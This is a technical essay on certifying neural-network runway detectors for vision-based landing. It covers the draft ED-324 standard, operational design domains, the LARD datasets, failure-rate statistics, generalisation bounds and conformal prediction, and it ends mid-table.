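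An FAA research report on verification methods, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), is less favorable to the existing framework. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, better ways to manage model uncertainty, and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations do not contradict the roadmap outright, since a regulation can be adequate while the accepted means of complying with it are not. The report was published in June 2026 but covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024, so it is weak evidence of how far methods have advanced since then.

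### The standard both sides are waiting for

For ordinary software, the FAA and EASA accept the same standard, numbered DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is preparing a counterpart for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It would add a layer for learned components between the ARP4754 system process and the existing software and hardware standards, and it follows the W-shaped process.

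ED-324 is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that a first SAE ballot, which closed in April, had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation on 1 August, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group does not expect to have the supporting information and worked use cases, which would show applicants how to apply the standard, until mid-2027. Even after publication, ED-324 would be voluntary until the authorities recognised it as a means of compliance.

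Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about the timing of the draft standard, because it wants to use the standard in its rulemaking under the AI Act. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process more than the evaluation of the finished model. That objection has some force, since developers can follow the process well and still not know how the network behaves in haze. But test results depend on the test images, and without a controlled process no one can establish where those images came from or whether the developers had already used them. An applicant who wants approval from both EASA and the FAA should probably expect to supply both kinds of evidence.

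The first edition will cover levels only up to DAL C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. If the safety assessment assigns a learned component a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. For vision-based landing, this limit favours a system that assists pilots who will see the runway in time to correct its errors, or one in which independent equipment keeps the effects of the network's errors no worse than major. A network that alone guides an airliner to the ground in fog would need DAL A, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard offers a way to approve it.

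## Which landings a dataset covers

EASA and the FAA both want a network's data to cover its operational design domain (ODD). For a landing system, the ODD sets the allowed range of aircraft positions and attitudes, runway appearances, lighting and weather. The main public datasets with a written ODD cover position and attitude fairly well but leave out darkness and bad weather. Nearly all their images come from satellite maps or flight simulators.

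### Writing the ODD for a landing

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) follow the draft of ED-324 to write an ODD for a runway detector and check a dataset against it. They start from the aircraft rather than the images. Three numbers describe the camera's position relative to the runway and three describe its attitude, and the permitted ranges for these six numbers define the approach cone. The dataset they check, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), was released in 2023. Its successor, LARD 2.0, has a different cone.

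| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 to 5,560 m before the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the threshold |
| Angle left or right of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2,500 m |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
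| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° at first, 10° in the last 2,500 m |

Such ranges can contradict the rest of the ODD. The aircraft heads for an aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold, where the runway begins. At 150 m before the aiming point, it has crossed the threshold, and the two nearest corners of the runway are behind its camera. Yet the ODD of LARD also requires the whole runway to be visible. LARD 2.0 avoids this conflict by stopping 280 m before the threshold, but its pitch range is ambiguous. The slides by Bougacha and colleagues give the permitted pitch as −5° to 15°, while their paper gives −15° to 5°. The two may follow opposite sign conventions, but an engineer who picked the wrong one would reject some valid images and accept some invalid ones.

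Besides the cone, Cappi and colleagues require a row of white bars at the threshold (the "piano"), an unobstructed view, and an aircraft that is in the cone of only one runway. They added the single-runway condition because a detector alone would struggle to tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use. They limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which rendered their images from satellite pictures, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The available images therefore determined the ODD, although the ODD should be defined first and the images chosen to cover it. The aircraft's designers can accept a smaller ODD, but crews could not then use the system at dusk.

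### Turning flight conditions into requirements on images

A detector receives only pixels, so its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of all images that a camera could take during a permitted landing. That set is infinite, and nobody can check a dataset against it directly. Cappi and colleagues therefore describe the set through properties that a program or an expert can check in an image.

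Some requirements on the dataset follow from geometry. The LARD 2.0 camera has a focal length of 887 pixels, so if the nose points 24° away from the runway's direction, the runway appears 887 × tan 24°, or about 395 pixels, from the centre of the image. If the aircraft is also 3° off the centreline, on the side that adds to this angle, the distance grows to about 450 pixels. To cover the permitted angles, the dataset must therefore contain runways at every horizontal position out to about 450 pixels from the centre.

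Weather is harder to express as numerical ranges. Cappi and colleagues suggest ranges of brightness and contrast, whose distributions may differ between airports because, for example, Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. But fresh snow and glare from a wet runway can both make an image bright, and a network may work on one and fail on the other. A dataset could cover the full range of brightness and still lack one of these conditions.

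Further requirements come from what people look for in a scene. The four-sided outline, the clear edge against the surroundings and the main markings define a runway. A control tower or tyre marks help people recognise one, but the detector must also work without them. The colour of the grass should make no difference. Cars and traffic signs indicate a motorway. Sorting features gives developers specific tasks, such as including runways with and without tyre marks. If an explanation tool later shows that the network relied on the grass, they change the training data or retrain. The sorting depends on distance, because from several kilometres away the markings may be invisible and only the outline separates a runway from a straight stretch of motorway.

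The resulting data requirements fall under four headings: suitable sources, completeness, representativeness and accurate labels. Cappi and colleagues checked LARD for the last three. They did not settle whether synthetic images are close enough to real camera images to be a suitable source.

### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts who write down ranges may miss how the parameters depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded situations instead. Their program places a bell-shaped function on each recorded situation, with a value of 1 at the situation itself and lower values further away. For a new situation x, it combines the values from all the recorded ones into a single score:

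α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Two recorded situations that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. The new situation counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The program uses held-back recorded situations to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share, such as 10%, of situations that belong inside the ODD.

A table of ranges permits every combination of values within those ranges, such as a steep bank just before touchdown, unless a rule excludes it. LARD 2.0 adds a few such rules by narrowing the roll and yaw ranges as the aircraft gets closer to the runway. Christensen and colleagues' method derives the dependencies between parameters from the data, but they tested it on aircraft collision avoidance, not on landing. In one experiment, they removed a region from the recorded data and checked whether the derived ODD still included it.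 The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points, wrongly included 55% of test points from that region. Their method included 4%, or 0.6% after they supplied points from the region as counterexamples.

The method's weakness is that gaps in the data become gaps in the ODD. For the vertical part of the collision-avoidance system, the program had 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test points it accepted were inside the true ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test points that were inside. For the horizontal part, it accepted 46%. A rare landing condition that no recorded flight had met would fall outside the derived ODD, which is at least cautious. But a dangerous condition in the recordings would fall inside, because the method considers only where data exists, not whether the aircraft was safe there.

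### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it contains images from every part of the ODD. It is representative if each condition is as frequent in the dataset as in operation. The two aims conflict for rare conditions. If one landing in 10,000 has a low sun ahead and a wet runway, a representative set of 110,000 images contains about 11 images of that condition, too few to measure an error rate. A set built for completeness might contain 5,000 such images, but its average error would be a poor estimate of the error in ordinary operation.

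The definition of representativeness that Cappi and colleagues quote is less demanding, since each parameter only has to match a specified distribution, which can differ from how airliners fly. LARD 2.0 draws positions and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges, whereas airliners normally stay near the centreline and a 3° path. Uniform sampling suits completeness, and for representativeness the same software can render recorded flight paths, such as those taken from the position reports that aircraft broadcast.

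Cappi and colleagues checked LARD mostly with plots. To check completeness, they plotted the camera positions in the cone and the airports on a world map. To check representativeness, they compared the training and test images by the runway's position in the image, the shape and area of its bounding box, and the share of the box that the runway fills. The distributions were similar, but this is weak evidence because the test set may not itself represent the ODD, and the same software produced most of both sets. The comparison also showed that few images contain a large box, so the dataset has few examples of the aircraft close to the runway.

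EASA's research project *MLEAP* looked for better measures. Over two years, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed more than 80 references and tried the methods that seemed applicable. Some were academic methods that the team had to program itself, and others were finished industrial tools. The team started with small practice datasets and ended with aviation data, including tables from a collision-avoidance system for drones, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic controllers, but none of the data concerned landing.

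The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method it tried could isolate even some of them. Most of the methods were designed for other purposes, so they measured these properties indirectly and an expert had to interpret the results. They gave results for tables and images but nothing useful for speech. The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), proposes that developers use the ODD to determine which data to collect, then use the trained model's behaviour to help find what is missing. An applicant therefore has no standard score for completeness or representativeness and has to combine several measures with expert judgement.

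### Images outside their own ODD

When the LARD dataset appeared in 2023, its creators knew of no other image dataset that showed runways from the front, as a landing aircraft's camera sees them. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) lists 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways at 16 airports, or about 450 images per runway. The test set contains about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 real images.

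Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, who study monitors that check the ODD in flight, compared each training image with the cone published for LARD. Only 7,868 of their 12,212 images, or 64%, were inside it. (Their images cover 27 runways, so they apparently left out the five that LARD reserves for comparing synthetic with real images.)

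Ducoffe and colleagues generated the approaches by adding normally distributed noise to the centre of each range, which may explain the count. A normal distribution has no limits, so some values can fall outside the range. If each of the six parameters independently fell outside its range in 7% of images, only 0.93⁶, or 65%, of the images would meet all six conditions. This explanation is a guess, because Dario and colleagues do not break down their count by parameter.

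The count is consistent with the earlier plots, in which the training images spanned the whole cone, because images can cover every part of the cone even when a third of them lie outside it. The draft standard therefore calls for a check in both directions, from the ODD to the data and from the data back to the ODD. Dario and colleagues could make the second check only for the cone, because LARD includes the camera's position and attitude for each image but not the weather. Showing that a dataset complies with a condition of the ODD requires a way to test whether its images meet that condition.

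The result also depends on which dataset's cone is used. An image with a yaw of 15° is outside LARD's cone but well inside LARD 2.0's. "Inside the ODD" is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges and the points from which they are measured.

### LARD 2.0

LARD 2.0 covers about 980 runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. For each runway, the software draws ten random poses in each of three distance segments. It renders each pose from five sources: Google Earth, the satellite maps of ArcGIS and Bing, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. These poses should produce about 147,000 images, but about 110,000 remained after quality control (the slides by Bougacha and colleagues list 115,259). All the images show clear daylight, because some sources cannot render night or bad weather.

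Bougacha and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 whose satellite pictures were too poor. They also discarded images in which the camera was inside a hillside or the runway had an implausible height profile. These exclusions probably leave mountainous and badly mapped airports underrepresented. Five renderings of one pose differ in appearance but not in geometry, so the dataset contains at most about 29,400 different views.

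In their first experiment, Bougacha and colleagues tested whether a detector benefits from training on runways just outside the ODD, where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. They trained two copies of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, one with these runways as targets and one without, and tested both on airports absent from the training data.

| Result on the test images | Trained inside the ODD only | Trained inside and just outside |
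|---|---|---|
| Runways found just outside the ODD, of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |
| mAP at IoU 0.5 when only runways inside the ODD count | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| mAP at IoU 0.5 when both kinds count | 0.908 | 0.967 |

The scoring rule, rather than a loss of skill inside the ODD, can account for nearly all of the fall from 0.967 to 0.870. When only runways inside the ODD count, an accurate box around a runway just outside it is scored as a false detection. If a detector found all 53,610 runways inside the ODD and 7,808 just outside it, with equal confidence in each and no other errors, the share of its boxes counted as correct would be 53,610 / (53,610 + 7,808), or 0.873. Its mAP would be about the same.

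The detector trained only inside the ODD also finds 4,632 of the outside runways, but its mAP drops much less, probably because it gives those detections low confidence. The mAP calculation takes boxes in order of confidence, so false detections that rank below all the correct ones do not lower the score.

Bougacha and colleagues also compute a version of mAP that counts whichever runways outside the ODD give the detector its best score. The two detectors score almost the same on this measure, 0.965 and 0.969. Bougacha and colleagues conclude that the wider training slightly reduces precision inside the ODD, but these figures are also compatible with no loss.

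Extra boxes can still matter at airports with parallel runways. Suppose an aircraft is on the centreline of one runway, and a second runway lies 300 m to the side with its threshold level with the first. At 6,000 m, the aircraft is 2.9° off the second runway's centreline, so both runways are inside the ODD. The second runway leaves the ODD at about 5,700 m and passes the doubled limit of 6° at about 2,850 m. The expected answer changes at each of these points, although the runway's appearance hardly changes. Early in the approach, a correct detector returns both runways, and another part of the system has to choose between them.

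The second experiment compared image sources. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of a newer detector, YOLOv11: one on each source, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. Bougacha and colleagues think it overfitted to X-Plane's modelled runways and textures. A shortage of data does not explain the result, since it was trained on 25,550 images, more than the 22,762 used for the best single-source detector, which was trained on Google Earth. ArcGIS and Bing both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and detectors trained on one worked reasonably well on the other.

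Bougacha and colleagues describe two other public datasets. BARS consists of X-Plane images with outlines of the runways and their markings. The Runway Landing Dataset (RLD), also mainly from X-Plane, contains whole landing sequences in varied weather, which LARD 2.0 lacks. The weak result for X-Plane might also apply to networks trained on these datasets, but it may not, because both are for segmentation, which marks the exact pixels of the runway.

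### From synthetic images to a real camera

Bougacha and colleagues scored all eleven detectors on synthetic images, so their results measure the gap between renderers but not the gap between a renderer and a real camera, which adds lens blur, vibration, dirt and automatic exposure. Satellite imagery contains photographs of real runways, but Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how its tool processes them, and that this processing may introduce biases.

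The 103 real images in LARD come from landing videos on YouTube and show 38 runways. Most of the cameras were in the cockpit, and the runways tend to appear towards the bottom right of the picture. With so few images, one missed runway changes the detection rate by about one percentage point. The videos lack the aircraft's position, so researchers can use the images to test whether a network finds the runway but not whether the resulting pose is right. Ducoffe and colleagues assume that the images lie inside the approach cone because they come from commercial flights, but nobody can check this the way Dario and colleagues did for the synthetic images.

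Ducoffe and colleagues designed a test to isolate the gap between synthetic and real images. A network trains on synthetic images of five runways and then looks for the same five in real footage, so a drop in its score could not be due to unfamiliar runways. They did not publish a score for this test. Dario and colleagues left out the real images because their network had trained only on synthetic ones. Bougacha and colleagues took a detector trained on all five sources and ran it on a cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they present this as a demonstration and give no score. Other researchers have scored detectors on LARD's ordinary and hard real images.

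A more precise measurement would need flights that record the camera's position and attitude. Engineers could then render the same view as each photograph and compare the network's errors on the photograph and the rendering. The difference would be the gap for that scene, and many pairs would show how the gap varies with distance and light. The results would apply only to the conditions flown, so rare conditions would again have the least evidence.

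### Errors in the labels

Software can label synthetic images by projecting the known corners of the runway into the picture. Cappi and colleagues conclude that this directly satisfies their accuracy requirement, but the projection is only as accurate as the coordinates, and each map or simulator puts the same runway in a slightly different place. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a corner 3 m out of position shifts the label by 0.4 pixels at 6,000 m and by 9.5 pixels at 280 m. With hand-drawn labels, the error in metres grows with distance, since a slip of one pixel corresponds to 0.3 m at 280 m but nearly 7 m at 6,000 m.

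For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues measured the corners separately in each source. Their software placed a virtual camera above each threshold, pointing straight down. According to their slides, an image classifier then selected 8,000 usable pictures from 12,000. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures drew a box around the white bars at the threshold, and the software converted the box's lower corners into coordinates.

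This corrects for offsets between sources, but it makes the labels depend on another network, and any systematic error in that network's output would affect both the training and test labels. The bars usually stop short of the pavement's edge, so the corners of a box around them may also differ from the runway corners in an aircraft's navigation database. An independent survey of a sample of runways could detect both errors.

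### Ten million combinations

By a rough count, a dataset of this size could cover only a small fraction of a wider ODD. Dividing each of the six geometric parameters into five bins gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four runway surfaces (dry, wet, snow-covered and worn) and eight sun directions give 640 combinations. Multiplying the two gives 10 million cells. The 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 would cover only 1.1% of these cells, even if no two images fell into the same one.

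Some cells are meaningless because the sun has no useful direction at night. Merging those cells leaves 7.8 million and raises the share to only 1.4%.

The dataset contains only clear-daylight images, which cover one of the four light levels and one of the five kinds of weather. It can therefore cover at most 5% of the cells, however many clear-day images are added. Geometry limits coverage less, since 29,400 views spread uniformly at random over the 15,625 geometric combinations would reach about 85% of them.

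A dataset doesn't need an image in every cell if neighbouring cells look alike. This is a reasonable assumption for position, because moving the aircraft a few metres shifts the runway corners by a small amount that engineers can calculate. It is less convincing for the surface, since snow can hide the markings altogether, and the X-Plane result suggests that a change of texture alone can disrupt a network's output. The bins can also be too coarse for one image each. With five equal distance bins, the nearest runs from 280 m to 1,424 m, and the apparent width of a 45 m runway shrinks from 142 pixels to 28 across it.

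Software testers also face too many combinations to test, and they often cover every pair of values instead. Here there are 1,165 pairs, such as "fog and a roll of 10°". Each image covers 45 of them, so fewer than a hundred well-chosen images could cover them all. The method relies on most faults needing only one or two particular values, and it is unclear whether that holds for runway networks. Glare from a wet runway, for example, needs a low sun, a wet surface and a sun direction straight ahead, and a dataset can include every pair of these values without ever combining all three. Pair coverage also makes a narrow dataset look broader than it is. A dataset limited to clear daylight that varied everything else could cover 73% of the pairs but at most 5% of the cells.

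Developers can instead target the combinations most likely to cause trouble. The two flight simulators behind LARD 2.0 can vary weather and light, and Bougacha and colleagues plan to use them to create dedicated subsets. The results then need careful weighting. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of 10,000 ordinary test images and on 20% of 1,000 images with glare from a wet runway. The failure rate over all the images is 1.9%, which describes neither condition. If such glare occurs in one landing in 10,000, the average weighted by frequency is 0.102%, which hides the 20% failure rate that matters under ICAO's limits for any one landing.

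The weighted average depends on how accurately the frequency of the glare is estimated, and the 20% figure depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the glare. Targeted sampling also cannot cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

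## What test statistics can prove about rare failures

Even if a dataset matched operation perfectly, its size would limit how small a failure rate it could demonstrate. Directly demonstrating the rates in aviation rules takes hundreds of thousands to billions of landings. Developers have therefore tried to get more out of the data they have, such as by counting every image as a test or searching a simulator for failures. Methods that appear to need fewer landings usually rely on an extra assumption instead.

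### Zero failures in n landings

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of landings, and the landings are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance that n landings all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers who have seen no failures rule out every value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

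(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−np), so np = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean landings is therefore about 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per landing takes about 300,000 landings without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year in flights of two and a half hours, lands 1.2 million times a year. It would reach 300,000 landings in three months and three billion in 2,500 years. One test aircraft flying ten approaches a day would need 82 years to reach 300,000.

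To be likely to pass such a test, a system must be much better than the test requires it to prove. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ would fail three times on average in 300,000 landings. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 30 times better than the rate being demonstrated. Testers can plan to tolerate one failure, but the upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 4.7/n, so the test needs 470,000 landings. They have to decide this beforehand, because a team that extends the test after each failure until the result is good enough will pass an inadequate system more than 5% of the time.

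The count also applies only to the exact network that was tested. If developers retrain it after a failure, the new weights have no test history. Engineers could count the earlier landings only by arguing that retraining did not change the rest of the network's behaviour, which is hard to do when nobody can link weights to functions.

### Images are not landings

An 80-second approach filmed at 10 images a second gives 800 images of one landing. After 375 approaches, a developer has 300,000 images. If the network handles all of them correctly and each counts as a trial, the failure rate appears to be below 10⁻⁵.

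That rate is per image, but the requirement applies to landings. If one badly wrong image is enough to spoil a landing, each landing has 800 chances to fail, and the limit per landing is 800 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.8%. Counting approaches gives the same limit, 3/375, so the extra images would not have lowered the limit even if they had been independent.

They are not independent, because successive images show the same runway in the same light through the same dirt on the lens. A common formula for the number of independent images that m images from one landing are worth is

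m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two images from the same landing. With a correlation of 0.1, 800 images are worth about 10 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

A Kalman filter can reject a single bad image, so the dangerous failure is a run of similar errors. An error rate per image doesn't measure how often such runs occur. If 1 image in 1,000 is wrong, the errors could be scattered at about one per approach, and the filter would reject them. They could also affect every image in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, which would be a failure rate of 10⁻³ per landing.

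*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) splits its images by whole landing sequences, so no sequence contributes to both training and test. The test set has 3,488 real images from nine flights. If every image were an independent trial, a perfect score would put the limit on the failure rate at about 0.09% per image. Counting each flight as one trial would give a limit of 28% per flight, using the exact formula because the 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials. The limit per approach would be lower if some flights included several approaches.

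Landings can be correlated too. Flights on the same day share the weather, and a test campaign usually uses one camera at a few airports. If failures depend mainly on how a runway looks, it is better to count airports than landings. LARD 2.0 reserves about 130 airports for testing. If a detector found every runway at those airports, the result would show only that it fails at fewer than about 2.3% of such airports.

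### A condition that a random test misses

Suppose fresh snow partly covers the runway markings in 1 landing in 10,000, and the network fails in 5% of those landings. Snow then adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate per landing, which is half of a total allowance of 10⁻⁵.

A developer who tests 10,000 landings chosen at random has a 37% chance of never meeting the snow, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.37. The chance of seeing at least one failure caused by snow is

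1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%.

About 95 in 100 such tests would therefore show no sign of the problem. The zero-failure limit of 3/10,000 would still be correct in all of them, because it is 60 times the failure rate that snow adds. Treating the clean result as evidence about snow would be a mistake, because the test most likely includes at most one snowy landing, and a single clean landing in snow is compatible with a failure rate there of up to 95%.

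A random test needs about 600,000 landings to have a 95% chance of including one of these failures in snow, while a test of only snowy landings needs 59. If the designers allow snow to add no more than 10⁻⁶ to the total failure probability per landing, the network must fail in fewer than 1% of snowy landings. A test of 300 snowy landings without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. Simulators can supply such landings cheaply, and importance sampling then weights the results by how often those landings really occur.

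With tests of this kind, the overall failure rate becomes a sum over conditions:

p = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

Here f is how often a condition occurs and p is the failure rate within it. The frequencies should come from a source other than the test landings, such as years of airport weather records, because a condition that turned up once in 10,000 test landings could occur as often as once in 2,100 landings, or far less often than once in 10,000.

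The sum leaves out any condition that nobody listed. Of these tests, only random landings limit how much unlisted conditions could add, and the limit is weak. After 10,000 landings without a failure, those conditions together could still add as much as 3 × 10⁻⁴. A low sum also would not satisfy ICAO's limits for any one landing, which apply to the 5%.

### Bounds on generalisation

EASA's concept paper asks developers for generalisation bounds, which limit how far a network's performance can drop on new images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report on EASA's second joint project with Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) list generalisation among the main subjects of the first project. They write that the first report examined how generalisation guarantees would fit into a safety assessment, alongside in-flight monitoring and filtering. EASA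 also made these guarantees the second task of its MLEAP research project.

The quantity of interest is the network's average error over all the images that operation could produce. Nobody can measure it, so the bound combines the average error on a sample with an allowance for luck. In the simplest textbook case, developers choose among M candidate networks that they fixed before seeing the data, and the one they choose makes no errors on n independent images. A candidate with a true error rate above ε gets through n images without an error with probability at most e^(−nε). The chance that any of the M candidates does so despite such an error rate is therefore at most M × e^(−nε). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

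error rate ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single network and a δ of 5%, this is 3/n again. Choosing among 1,000 candidates raises it to 9.9/n.

If the chosen network does make errors on the sample, a standard formula is

error rate ≤ observed rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For one network tested on 10,000 images, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would take 15 billion images, because the allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, n. Other formulas give tighter bounds at low error rates, but they do not improve on 3/n.

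If developers apply the bound to the training images, M has to count every network that training could have produced, and for a large network that number is enormous. Even a small network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 256^1,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. If such a network made no errors on the 110,000 images of LARD 2.0, and the images were independent, the formula would limit its error rate to 5,000%. Every network meets that limit, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to 100% would take about 5.5 million images, and lowering it to 10⁻⁵ would take about 550 billion.

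Other bounds replace the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a type of network could fit whatever their labels were. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, this bound is also far above 1 for networks with more weights than training examples. More fundamentally, the slides point out that a network that has fitted random labels has the same VC dimension as one that has fitted the true labels, so the bound is the same for both. PAC-Bayesian bounds depend instead on how far training has moved the network from a starting point chosen without the data. They can be much tighter, but they still include a term like ln(1/δ)/n, so they cannot be tighter than the bound from a clean test of a single fixed network.

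Developers can avoid the huge M by fixing the network before testing it on images that played no part in its development. If they use those images to choose between networks, the limit depends on M again. Cima and colleagues accept that a team may evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantee. Choosing among 20 networks only doubles the limit, from 3/n to 6/n. Uncounted choices are worse because nobody can then say what M is. This happens, for example, when a developer looks at each test result and adjusts the next version.

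All these formulas also assume that the test sample and the images encountered in operation come from the same distribution. Cima and colleagues call ensuring that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development an essential prerequisite. This is very hard to meet for very small failure rates. If 5% of landings take place at dusk and the test includes none of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5%, however many clean daylight images the test contains. For a limit of 10⁻⁵ established in testing to hold in operation without further argument, the conditions missing from the test would have to make up far less than 1 landing in 100,000. A bound calculated from LARD 2.0 would apply only to further clear-daylight renderings produced in the same way.

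### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction widens a network's output until the result contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases. It does not limit how often the network itself is wrong. The method needs no changes to training, only a set of calibration images that the network has not trained on.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to bounding boxes in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. A box that cuts off part of the runway can remove corners that the next network needs, and Zouzou and colleagues consider a pose unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

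Their program runs the detector on the calibration images and pairs each predicted box with the true one. For each of the four sides, it records how many pixels the runway extends beyond the box, with a negative number if the box had room to spare. It then sorts the n values for that side in ascending order and takes the one at position

(1 − α/4) × (n + 1), rounded up,

where α is the share of boxes that may miss part of the runway. In use, it moves that side of every new box outward by this value. The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with probability at least 1 − α.

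The guarantee holds because, if a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 99 calibration images and the 95th smallest error as the margin, the new error exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest of 100, which has a probability of 5%. Dividing α by four accounts for the four sides, since if each side falls short with probability at most α/4, the chance that any of them does is at most α.

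Zouzou and colleagues trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD. In the conformal experiments, they enlarged the detectors' boxes either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to each box's width and height. They ran these experiments on 20% of the 2,315 test images and set α to 0.3, so at least 70% of the enlarged boxes should contain the runway.

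| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Stretch | Average margin per side (pixels) | mAP (%) | C-mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | – | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 1.16 | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 1.13 | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | – | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 1.13 | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
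| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 1.11 | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

All four versions exceeded the 70% target, probably because dividing α among the sides is conservative. Each coverage figure has an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, because 20% of the test set is only about 460 images, so the order of the four could easily change in another test. The stretch is the average square root of the ratio of new to old box area, so values of 1.11 to 1.16 mean that the boxes grew by roughly a quarter to a third in area.

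Zouzou and colleagues introduced C-mAP, a score calculated like mAP, except that a detection counts only if the box also contains the entire runway. The detectors without margins score almost zero on it, despite an mAP of 97% to 98%. This is partly because the rule is so strict that a box fails if it cuts off a hundredth of a pixel. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged the score over rules requiring between 80% and 100% of the runway to be inside the box, the detectors scored 47% and 52% without margins and 81% to 82% with them. A margin picked by hand would also raise the score, but the developer would not know in advance what share of boxes it would fix.

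The guarantee covers only boxes that the program can pair with a runway. Enlarging boxes doesn't correct the error when the detector misses the runway and draws no box, or when it draws one around a taxiway instead.

An α of 0.3 is also far above any figure for landing guidance. Lowering it makes the boxes larger and requires more calibration images. The position in the sorted list cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 4/α − 1. An α of 10⁻⁵ needs almost 400,000 independent boxes, a little more than the number of clean landings needed to demonstrate the same rate directly. With the minimum number of boxes, the margin for each side is its largest error in the calibration set, so one badly labelled runway could determine it.

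### Coverage within a rare group

The share of boxes that contain the runway is an average over all images. If snow covers the markings in 1 landing in 10,000, the overall share could be 95% even if it is 95.01% in ordinary landings and zero in those with snow-covered markings.

The LARD test set contains a less extreme case, since only 103 of its 2,315 images, or about 4%, are real. If the enlarged boxes contained the runway in 77% of the synthetic images and in none of the real ones, the overall figure would still be 73.6%, above the target. Zouzou and colleagues report coverage only for the whole test set, so their results don't show how the method did on the real images. The overall figure could also hide a difference between distant and close runways. A fixed margin of 9 pixels per side more than doubles the width of a 15-pixel box but widens a 300-pixel box by only 6%. If errors grow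 with the size of the box, distant runways get more coverage than they need and close ones get too little. A margin proportional to box size should reduce this imbalance, but not one between snow and dry pavement.

Group-wise conformal prediction sorts the calibration images into groups and calculates separate margins for each. The guarantee then holds within every group, but each group needs its own 4/α − 1 boxes. The table shows the effect on the snow example if developers collect landings at random and count one box per landing.

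| Share of boxes that may miss part of the runway (α) | Minimum boxes in the group | Random landings needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 130,000 |
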